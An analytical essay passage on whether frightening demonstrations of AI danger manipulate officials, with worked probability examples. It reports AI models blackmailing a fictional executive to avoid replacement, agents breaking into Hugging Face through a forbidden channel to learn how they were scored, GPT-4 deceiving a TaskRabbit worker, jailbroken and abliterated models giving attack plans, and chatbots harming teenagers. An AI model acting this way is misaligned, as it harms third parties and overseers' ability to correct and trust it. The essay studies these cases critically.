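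Evidence from markets supports the critics. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) describe research finding that company managers sharply increased their cash reserves and expressed more worry about hurricanes after one struck nearby, although their actual risk had not changed. The reserves returned to normal as the event receded. In another case, people rushed to buy health insurance on badly polluted days, and many cancelled once the air cleared.

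Roeser (2019) replies that avoiding probability neglect shouldn't lead to "complexity neglect", and that science and statistics should inform moral emotions, which should in turn inform decisions. Slovic similarly thinks that analysis should correct feelings, but also that feelings show us what we value.

Roeser and her critics are largely answering different questions. Her argument is most convincing on whether a risk of a given size is acceptable, and theirs on how large the risk is. Suppose a member of Congress watches a frightening clip about a dangerous AI model. If he is indignant that a company released the model without consulting anyone, he may have noticed something that a casualty estimate leaves out. If he also feels an attack must be imminent, the clip may simply have made one easy to picture. An advocate who cites Roeser to defend such a clip should therefore say which of these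 reactions she was hoping for.

### True reminders that go too far

Bordalo and his colleagues show why advocates can manipulate officials even with facts that are true and important, though Noggle's standard might suggest otherwise. For example, a salesman truthfully tells a customer that her new phone could break. She hadn't been thinking about that risk, and it is relevant to whether she should buy insurance. But now she can think of little else, so she pays too much for a policy.

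The economists contrast two kinds of forgetful shopper. When a shop reminds the first kind about a $4 sales tax, she adds $4 to the price in her head and makes a better decision. The second kind is surprised by the tax, so she dwells on the price, forgets what she liked about the product, and cuts back by more than $4 would justify. Many researchers have measured a reminder's benefit by how much it changes behaviour. By that measure the second shopper benefited more, although she may be worse off than if nobody had reminded her.

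This doesn't refute Noggle, since he requires salience to be proportionate to importance, and for the second shopper it is excessive. But it does mean that pointing out a true and important fact can do more than inform. It also undermines a common defence of frightening briefings, that officials had neglected the danger and the briefing changed their minds. One would expect a big change from an overreaction as well as from a badly needed correction.

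Bordalo and his colleagues suggest testing whether surprise caused a reaction by repeatedly showing people the reminder. If it did, the reaction should shrink as the reminder becomes normal. For officials, this could mean showing a committee the current rate of dangerous answers every month and checking whether its members still want the measures they demanded after the first demonstration.

It matters that the reminder continues, because people easily forget a risk that nobody mentions. Households rush to buy flood insurance after a flood and later lose interest, but the later calm may be the mistake, rather than the initial rush. Even with a monthly reminder, the test is imperfect, since people also get used to real dangers.

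A message can also affect people who don't need it without affecting those who do. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which a reminder of what else money could buy made thrifty people more careful, while the overspenders it was meant for carried on as before. A clip shown to a full committee may likewise make an already anxious member overly fearful and leave a complacent one unmoved.

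### An illustration with numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, an official is considering measures against an AI-assisted attack that would cost his country $10 billion. Informed estimates put the chance of this attack in the next decade at 1% to 10%. He has read the estimates and doesn't dispute them, but he votes as though the chance were 0.1%.

If a measure would prevent the attack completely, and we count only money, it is worth buying at any price up to:

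probability of the attack × $10 billion

The table shows what he would be willing to spend at different levels of concern, and how that compares with the lowest and highest informed estimates.

| He acts as if the chance were | He would spend up to | Judged by the 1% estimate | Judged by the 10% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | 10 times too little | 100 times too little |
| 0.5% | $50 million | Half the right amount | 20 times too little |
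| 1% | $100 million | Right | 10 times too little |
| 5% | $500 million | 5 times too much | Half the right amount |
| 10% | $1 billion | 10 times too much | Right |
| 30% | $3 billion | 30 times too much | 3 times too much |

An appeal that raises the official's estimate from 0.1% to as much as 1% brings it closer to every informed estimate, though it may still be too low. An appeal that raises it above 10% leaves it higher than all of them. Between 1% and 10%, whether the appeal overshoots depends on which informed estimate is right.

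Suppose a clip moves him to 5% and the lowest estimate is right. He used to underestimate the risk by a factor of ten and now overestimates it by a factor of five. His estimate is closer, but his worst possible mistake now loses more money. Before, he might have turned down a measure that was worth $100 million and cost about $10 million, losing about $90 million. Now he might pay $500 million for that measure and lose $400 million. If the highest estimate is right, the clip has helped him a great deal.

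An overshoot may also make no difference to the vote at hand. If the bill costs $60 million, every informed estimate of the risk justifies supporting it, and the official will vote for it whether the clip has moved his estimate to 1% or to 30%. The overshoot may still do harm later, because he will take the 30% into the next vote, which may be about a measure costing $2 billion.

Now suppose the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. The official's original attitude then matches the least worried expert's, and it isn't clear that he needs correcting. A clip that moves him to 5% makes him 50 times too concerned by that expert's estimate, but still only half as concerned as he should be by the most worried expert's.

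Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because there is more than one way to average. If he thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, gives 1%. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, and adding someone who says 50% would raise it to 20%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low estimates. If the lower estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean would drop from 1% to 0.1%, while the ordinary average would hardly change. Whoever chooses the experts can therefore strongly influence what counts as an overshoot.

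### The disputed benchmark

The main difficulty with proportionate salience is that judging whether an appeal produces too much fear requires knowing how much is right, and the two sides usually disagree about that. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in the Daisy advertisement's appeal to fear. But whether the advertisement made voters too afraid of Barry Goldwater, for example, depends on how likely he was to start a nuclear war, and the two campaigns would hardly have agreed on that.

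An accusation of manipulation can do little more than restate the accuser's view of the risk. Someone who thinks AI is safe will see almost any frightening clip as disproportionate, and someone who expects a disaster will say the same of almost any reassuring briefing. An official who hears both complaints learns what each person believes about AI, but not whether the clip or the briefing is manipulative.

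We could judge whether fear is proportionate to a risk by the advocate's own estimate of that risk, just as Noggle judges manipulation by what the influencer believes. This standard shows whether she is sincere, but it would let the most alarmed people frighten officials the most.

The standard is more useful for narrower claims. Perhaps nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but someone can count how many of 200 test runs ended in a lockout. If only one did, a clip that makes lockouts seem routine is disproportionate, whatever one thinks about the larger danger. But this won't help when everyone accepts the count and disagrees about what it implies.

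### The endorsement test

Another approach is the endorsement test, which an influence passes if the person influenced would still accept it after a full explanation of how it worked and what it was for. If the legislator learns that the advocate picked the most frightening of ten typical clips because she thought he was too calm, he may well think that was fair. He won't think so if he learns that she showed him one run and left out the other 199.

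The test works particularly well for questions about values. Parmer describes a surgeon who suspects that her patient will refuse a cancer operation because he gives too much weight to the feeding tube and the painful recovery. She will tell him about both, but she is considering quoting the operation's success rate instead of its failure rate. No expert can tell her how much a feeding tube ought to matter to this man. If he learned why she chose that figure and didn't mind, he would seem to have no grounds for complaint.

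The timing of the question matters, however. A terrified official may be grateful that someone scared him, because his fear seems justified to him while he feels it. It would be better to ask him beforehand or some weeks later, or to ask a colleague with similar views who has read the explanation but hasn't seen the clip. A fair appeal can also fail the test, since a proud official may reject any attempt to influence him that assumed he was complacent.

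Parmer's deeper worry is that people who design nudges can rely on others to reason well and still steer them towards the designers' own ends. An advocate could brief a committee every month on a different aspect of one danger, always accurately and in proportion, until the committee had no time for any other danger. The members might endorse every briefing, but a full explanation would have to cover the whole campaign, including the dangers it left no time to discuss.

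Officials also decide for other people, whereas the surgeon's patient decides for himself. Legislators might be happy to learn that an advocate had exaggerated a danger if the exaggeration gave them a popular cause. The test for officials should therefore be whether they could defend the influence to the people who will live under the law.

Requiring a full explanation brings back some of the original difficulty, because the explanation has to include how typical the clip is and what informed people think of the danger. If their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, it has to include that too. It is then the official's job to decide which estimate to act on. The test doesn't determine which estimate is right, but an appeal fails it if it would have worked only on someone who didn't know about the disagreement.

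## Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour

Most demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour are existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. If a company tells Congress that its chatbot never explains how to build a weapon, an advocate can refute the claim with a single genuine transcript, even if she needed 500 attempts to get it.

An official who has to set a budget or draft a rule also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs, how much harm it adds, whether current models still do it, and how much it depended on the way the demonstration was staged. Even a completely genuine demonstration can leave her with the wrong idea about any of these.

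### Test tubes at the White House

In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The "stunt" alarmed the officials and alerted them to the danger, according to Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*.

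Published accounts disagree about which chatbot was used. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help and put the unassembled pieces into tubes for a colleague to take to the meeting. A Bloomberg passage reproduced in the chemistry blog post *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) credits Anthropic's Claude instead. In that version, Esvelt bought the DNA for Casagrande, whom Anthropic had allowed to brief the government freely on his findings. The two men may have used both chatbots, but an official who wanted to ask the developer what it had done about the problem would have needed to know which company to contact.

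The materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. Chemjobber thought the officials had been easy to fool and that Casagrande might as well have brought them a raw steak. This is unfair, because the box showed that someone could order the DNA, which a transcript could not show. Still, the buyer was a professor of genetics, and the ease of his purchase is a fact about the companies that sell DNA more than about chatbots. An official could reasonably conclude that DNA orders needed stricter checks, but not that a chatbot now enabled anyone to make a virus.

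Casagrande (2023) gave senators a more careful account that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. He reported that leading models could give useful and accurate information about every step towards a biological weapon. His team asked each question at least ten times because the answers varied. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time.

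He added that these tests could not show whether the information was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library. His firm and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran an early experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. The teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better than those with only the internet, but did no better on the science. There were too few teams to be confident of either result.

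Casagrande was concerned partly because one model was improving. Its older versions had done much worse on the same kind of questions, so he expected the errors to become rarer within a year. A dozen test tubes couldn't show that trend, and an official would have needed the error rates for the older and newer versions to see why an expert was worried about a tool that still made so many mistakes.

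### How much difference the AI makes

Casagrande's tests did not establish uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means already available. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who tried to make a certain weapon would succeed with a search engine and a library. If the rate would be the same with a chatbot, the uplift is zero, however chilling the chatbot's answers are. If the rate would rise to 5 in 1,000, the chatbot makes success five times as likely, but the transcripts might look the same in both cases.

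Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group. In trials by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude. In the May 2025 trials, Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, and Anthropic activated stricter safeguards. These results are much better evidence of uplift than a box of tubes, though writing a better plan does not show that someone could carry it out.

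Uplift also depends on the user's skill. The New York Times showed alarming transcripts to seven experts. Jens Kuhn, who used to work in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that a novice could do much with the instructions, and compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. The newspaper also cites research, some of it funded by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices with certain laboratory skills but not much with the full range of tasks needed to build a virus. An official who hears only that "AI can help make bioweapons" won't know whether to worry about novices or skilled biologists.

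Companies use the same idea to defend themselves. In June 2026 the White House moved quickly to have Anthropic's Fable 5 model taken out of use after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models, including some that anyone can download, could do the same things, as PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports. If that was true, withdrawing one model would have achieved little, but the danger would also have been more widespread than the officials thought.

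### Old models in congressional offices

CivAI, the non-profit that gives live software demonstrations, has shown another biological demonstration in Washington. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen built an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens, with a button users could click to have any step explained. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, CivAI had given about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees by January 2026.

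One demonstration shocked senior congressional staff, who said that lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. The staff learned that they could not take that assurance at face value.

But the models that TIME saw, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from an older generation, and the companies had since tightened their safeguards. The lobbyists may have been roughly right if they were talking about the newest models. Staff had not seen enough to conclude that the lobbyists had lied or that every current model would answer.

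An old model is better evidence of what knowledge current models have than of what they will refuse to do. If last year's model had the knowledge to explain a difficult laboratory procedure, this year's almost certainly does too, since developers rarely make a model less knowledgeable. But last year's model is weak evidence of whether this year's will refuse to explain the procedure, because companies can change that between versions. A presenter can explain in one sentence that the demonstration shows what knowledge models have and that refusals need testing on the latest version.

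Old models also still matter, even though newer ones have better safeguards. When reporters at The New York Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, it refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which then went into detail. Anthropic said the suggestion was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. When the reporters used a standard method of getting round ChatGPT's safeguards, it discussed details of the virus from the White House briefing almost three years earlier. So a staff member who left CivAI's demonstration believing that the problem was current had some support for that belief, though not from the demonstration itself.

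Google told TIME that it had not been able to review the research, and that an expert would need to assess whether the answers were correct and whether anyone could act on them. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below its threshold for danger in the company's own trials. CivAI's other founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, said that independent biologists and virologists had checked the instructions and found them "by and large correct". These claims are compatible, because instructions can be mostly correct and still not help a novice enough to matter. An official without scientific training can't judge this by watching the demonstration, and neither could TIME's reporter, by the reporter's own account.

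### The session with unnamed models

Officials at the April 2026 House session could not have looked up any such replies, because the organisers concealed the models' names. The presenters came from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security research centre that studies how terrorists use new technology. They explained the difference between "censored" models, such as the usual versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the refusal mechanism.

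NCITE researchers asked two models, one with safeguards and one with its safeguards removed, to plan an attack on the celebrations in Washington for America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused and the other gave step-by-step instructions, according to a Politico report that the House Homeland Security Committee reprinted. Removing the safeguards explains the difference if the models were otherwise identical, but something else might have contributed if they weren't, and outsiders can't tell without the models' names. The comparison also doesn't measure uplift, which would have required a third group working with a search engine.

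Members drew different lessons from the session. Gabe Evans of Colorado accurately described it as showing "what happens when you take those guardrails off of AI". Andy Ogles of Tennessee was struck by how easily people could get most of the tools, and thought this made it more likely that the wrong person would get them. August Pfluger of Texas said that AI is supposed to have guardrails on questions such as how to terrorise a school.

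Popular chatbots mostly have the safeguards that Pfluger rightly says AI should have, but the session was about models from which someone had removed them. A law requiring every AI company to install safeguards would do little about a model that people had already downloaded and altered, so a legislator who thought he had been watching an ordinary chatbot could easily vote for the wrong remedy.

There are good reasons to hide the names. Reporters were waiting outside, and a published list of compliant models would have helped the people NCITE was worried about. But the organisers could have given committee staff the names in confidence, along with each model's download count. The staff could then have checked Ogles's point about availability, probably the most important thing anyone learned that afternoon.

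### The blackmail experiment

In the most famous demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave AI models the role of "Alex", an email assistant that could read all of a fictional company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, they also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests.

The model could learn from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. The prompt included an instruction to think about its situation before acting, but no instruction to blackmail anyone.

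The researchers also made the alternatives to blackmail seem unworkable. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The researchers then ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. The table shows the blackmail rates for ten of them, in the main version and in one where the model had no assigned goal and faced only replacement.

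| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. This control condition shows that finding a secret was not enough to make the models blackmail someone. In another test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. Its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high for a model instructed against it.

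Anthropic acknowledged that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, did not expect these scenarios to be common, and had found nothing to suggest that models were spontaneously inclined to blackmail. Real situations usually offer better options. The prompts also placed all the important facts together, which may have encouraged the models to use the affair simply because it was mentioned.

The model might also have recognised the test. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before it acted. It stated that the scenario was real in about 107 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in about 59 of them. It stated that it was in a test in about 324 runs, and blackmailed him in about 21 of them.

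This could mean the experiment underestimates what models would do in reality. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the model to believe one thing or the other, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match how it produced its answer. Anthropic said it could not be sure of any conclusion from this test.

### What people heard

Headlines often left out these caveats. Nolan's (2025) *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, among the first articles to cover the result, says at the top that the test was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline could think the engineer was real. FOX 5 DC's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* also mentions the experiments only below its headline. The part about letting humans die refers to a separate scenario that Anthropic called "extremely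 contrived".

By the following spring, accounts of the experiment had become even less accurate. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quoted Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, as saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail experiment, the researchers had given the models access to all the emails. Llama 4 Maverick also didn't blackmail anyone in the main version, although it did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

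An older case changed in a similar way as people retold it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described how the model deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Yet people often retold the case as a story about an AI that thought up the deception and carried it out alone.

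A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The remark doesn't make the results less true, but it suggests why the experiment involved an affair, a threat and a 5 p.m. deadline rather than a less dramatic scenario. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled things and coached whistleblowers. Quiet sabotage might be a greater danger than blackmail to a company considering AI agents, but it is harder to present as a vivid story.

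By the standard of proportionate salience, the remark is innocent if the team wanted officials to give a neglected risk the attention it deserved. A team with that aim would also want officials to remember that the scenario was artificial. It could help them remember by including the staging in the anecdote, which would still be striking and would be harder to misreport: "We built a fictional company where blackmail was almost the only way for the AI to avoid replacement, and most models used it."

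### What the experiment proved

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the study "irresponsible". He told Fox Business that the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that they had left blackmail as the only logical result. He said the model was following a form of instruction rather than scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour outside the laboratory.

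His figure is about right. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, wrote that the team had iterated "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". But the claim about instruction is too strong. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in more than a third of runs when the prompt told it not to. The models could also always have accepted being replaced. Llama did, or at least did something other than blackmail, in every run of the main version.

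Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the blackmail experiment, defends it as an existence proof. He agrees that the scenario is unrealistic, but Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and doesn't want them to blackmail people even in bizarre situations. The experiment showed that this training had failed to prevent blackmail, even though nobody had told the model to misbehave. Some critics think the model was merely continuing what looked like fiction. Hubinger thinks that is probably a large part of the explanation, but that a model that blackmails people whenever its situation resembles a thriller is still a problem.

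This answers the complaint about 200 revisions well, as long as the claim is only that the behaviour can happen. A locksmith who tries 200 picks before one opens a door has still found a weakness in the lock, but he hasn't learned how often burglars get in. Because the experiment came from a similar search, its 96% is a poor guide to how AI agents behave in offices.

To estimate how often agents would commit this kind of blackmail in practice, one would have to calculate:

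rate of blackmail = share of tasks that resemble the scenario × rate of blackmail in those tasks

If one task in ten million resembled the scenario, a 96% rate would mean slightly less than one case of blackmail per ten million tasks. If one in a thousand did, it would mean almost one case per thousand. The experiment measures only how often blackmail occurs in the scenario, and an official who remembers "96%" may not realise that it doesn't measure how often tasks resemble the scenario.

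The results for other companies' models are more informative than Sacks's criticism suggests. The researchers revised the prompts to provoke two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, and Lynch said he was "shocked" when the same prompts worked on other models. Because the researchers did not tune the prompts for Gemini or Grok, the rates for those models are the study's best evidence that the weakness is widespread. The behaviour may still have a common cause, since all the models learned from much the same human writing, in which cornered characters often resort to blackmail.

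Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think research on AI "scheming" is repeating the mistakes of an earlier field. In the 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes collected impressive anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his chimpanzee, Nim, did with his trainers. He found the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who mostly produced strings of signs until he got what he wanted. Funding for the field soon collapsed.

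Their paper mainly criticises the blackmail study for revealing little about how inclined models are to behave this way, because the study used a story written to encourage it. Similarly, an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that he would be violent offstage. They also suggest testing whether a result depends on its sinister story. A model that wavers between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend may be doing the same thing as one that wavers about shutting itself down, but the dessert case wouldn't be reported as a threat to humanity.

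The critics' more general objection that studies lack control conditions doesn't fit the blackmail study well, since it had one, and they acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI is improving fast and chimpanzees weren't. Researchers who wait until they have every possible control may publish after the models they tested are obsolete.

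They also respond to an argument many advocates would make, that we should accept weaker evidence when a catastrophe is possible. They answer that how bad an outcome would be should not affect how likely we think it is. This is right, but advocates still have a good argument, because an official can buy insurance against a risk she puts at 2%. She doesn't need anyone to make it feel like 50%, and if the case for the insurance holds only at 50%, the advocate should say so.

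Reporting how hard the behaviour was to elicit would make demonstrations more useful. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests and suggests measuring how long people need to get a model to misbehave. A demonstration proves that the behaviour is possible whether it took a team of experts hundreds of attempts or a teenager ten minutes, but an official should react very differently to the two cases.

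The result is also becoming outdated. According to Claw Times, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for this kind of behaviour. Someone who tells officials in late 2026 that Claude blackmails people 96% of the time is describing a model that Anthropic has since replaced. CivAI still invites the public to watch leading models "execute blackmail to avoid shutdown", which is fine if the screen shows the date and the name of each model.

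A perfect score on a famous test isn't conclusive, though, since later models may have read about it in training. Anthropic guarded against this in its research on the problem by using models whose initial training ended before it published the scenario. The new failures Lynch and his colleagues found in 2026 suggest that removing one bad behaviour doesn't remove all of them.

### The best of twenty attempts

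Selection can also mislead in a simpler way, as with the clip of the one lockout in 200 runs. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and a presenter shows him an alarming result. He knows that a single test would produce such a result 90% of the time if the models were dangerous and 30% of the time if they weren't.

His odds before the demonstration are 1 to 9. The result is three times as likely if the models are dangerous as if they are not, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. His estimate should rise from 10% to 25%.

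Now suppose the presenter ran 20 independent tests, would have shown the official any alarming result, and didn't mention the other tests. If the models are dangerous, she was almost certain to get at least one alarming result. If they aren't, the chance that all 20 tests came out harmless was 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so she still had a 99.9% chance of getting at least one alarming result. The official has learned almost nothing, and his estimate should stay at 10%. The table shows how quickly the evidence loses its value.

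| Attempts behind the one shown | Chance of at least one success if dangerous | Chance if not dangerous | Estimate should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 12% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 10% |

If the official thinks he is seeing the only attempt, his estimate will be 25%, which is wrong by 15 percentage points, although nothing on the screen was false. Even two hidden attempts besides the one he saw would remove most of the effect.

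The tests would have been excellent evidence if the presenter had told him how many of the 20 succeeded. If 18 did, he should be almost certain that the models are dangerous. If 13 did, his estimate of the probability that they are dangerous should rise to about 18%. If 12 did, it should fall to about 1%, because harmless results are much rarer among dangerous models than among safe ones. The same clip could come from a set of tests that should alarm him or from one that should reassure him.

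These figures assume that the tests are independent, which real ones often aren't. A team that rewrites its prompt after every failure learns as it goes, so an eventual success is even less surprising. But the official's 30% was a guess. If a safe model would produce the result only once in a million tests, a single success is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, even after 20 attempts. Selection therefore matters little for a true existence proof, because one case refutes the claim that something never happens, however many attempts came before it.

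### When the danger is no longer staged

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

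The AI agents in the July incident broke into a real company, and nobody had written the attack as a scenario. This makes it a better example than another test with a fictional company for an advocate who wants to show that AI agents can attack a third party without being asked to. It also weakens the argument that such behaviour appears only where researchers have scripted it. Sacks said in April that there were no examples of blackmail outside the laboratory. The incident doesn't refute that claim, which was only about blackmail, but it makes his reassurance less comforting.

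Politicians have begun to cite incidents like these as evidence. Representative Ted Lieu argued for an AI "kill switch" by citing disclosures from Anthropic and Meta that their models had got into external systems during testing. He also cited the June order against Anthropic's models as evidence that the government was improvising. Because he named the companies, a colleague who doubts him can ask them for records, which wouldn't be possible if he had relied on a closed-session demonstration of an unnamed model.

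Real incidents have some of the same weaknesses as staged ones. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test of hacking, so their behaviour is better evidence of how agents act in that situation than of how an assistant that books hotel rooms would act. The figure of 700 may not represent 700 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents were in contact with one another and a few of them may have drawn in the rest. We also hear about the evaluations that go wrong but seldom learn how many others ran without trouble.

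An incident doesn't settle the question of uplift either. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for a terrorist attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had sought information already available online. Officials still couldn't tell how much difference the AI had made.

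Officials can't responsibly wait for a clear case of AI helping someone build a biological weapon, since such a weapon could kill a very large number of people. Records of foiled attempts may provide earlier evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports on the company's disclosures about people who tried to misuse Claude. But such reports cover only the attempts that the company noticed and chose to disclose.

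Staged tests are also better at finding causes. A laboratory can rerun the evaluation in isolation, with and without a channel between the agents, and count the attacks in each case. Nobody can rerun the events of July 2026 to see whether the agents would still have attacked without the message board. An official deciding whether to require stricter separation between agents would learn more from comparing the two counts than from the break-in or a live demonstration of one.

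## Testimony from victims and their families

Three parents described real events to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Megan Garcia's son Sewell died by suicide at fourteen after long romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam had confided in ChatGPT. A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son began to harm himself while using Character.AI and now lived in a treatment centre. All three spoke under oath, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

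Doe asked for safety tests and outside certification before release, and for the right to sue in open court instead of closed arbitration. Garcia asked for companies to publish their research and to use age checks that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He later called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either.

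### What the companies and lawmakers did

No company sent a witness, although the chair, Senator Josh Hawley, said he had asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to come or send someone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a post that morning promising stricter rules for teenagers, including trying to contact a minor's parents if the minor seemed suicidal. OpenAI released parental controls about two weeks later. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed the controls in minutes.

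In court, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued in November 2025 that he had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her lawsuit.

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act a month after the hearing. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and penalise companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of dead and injured children watched the Judiciary Committee approve it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Another bipartisan chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, followed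 in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The House passed its own package on children's online safety that month by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the "duty of care" that many senators consider essential, which would require platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. The two chambers still hadn't agreed in October. Senator Rand Paul had just blocked an attempt to pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act by unanimous consent, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

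On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a chatbot law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law.

It's hard to say how much of this the testimony caused. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed* credits the committee vote to the families' stories, and Hawley said the vote overcame heavy lobbying by the industry. But Congress had shown sympathy for bereaved parents before. An earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 but never passed the House.

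A moving hearing may also do more to get a bill started than to decide what it says. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to have state rules exempt some of their key products. Which products are exempt depends on how the rules define their terms, and companies have more lawyers to work on those definitions than families do.

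### What one family's story can show

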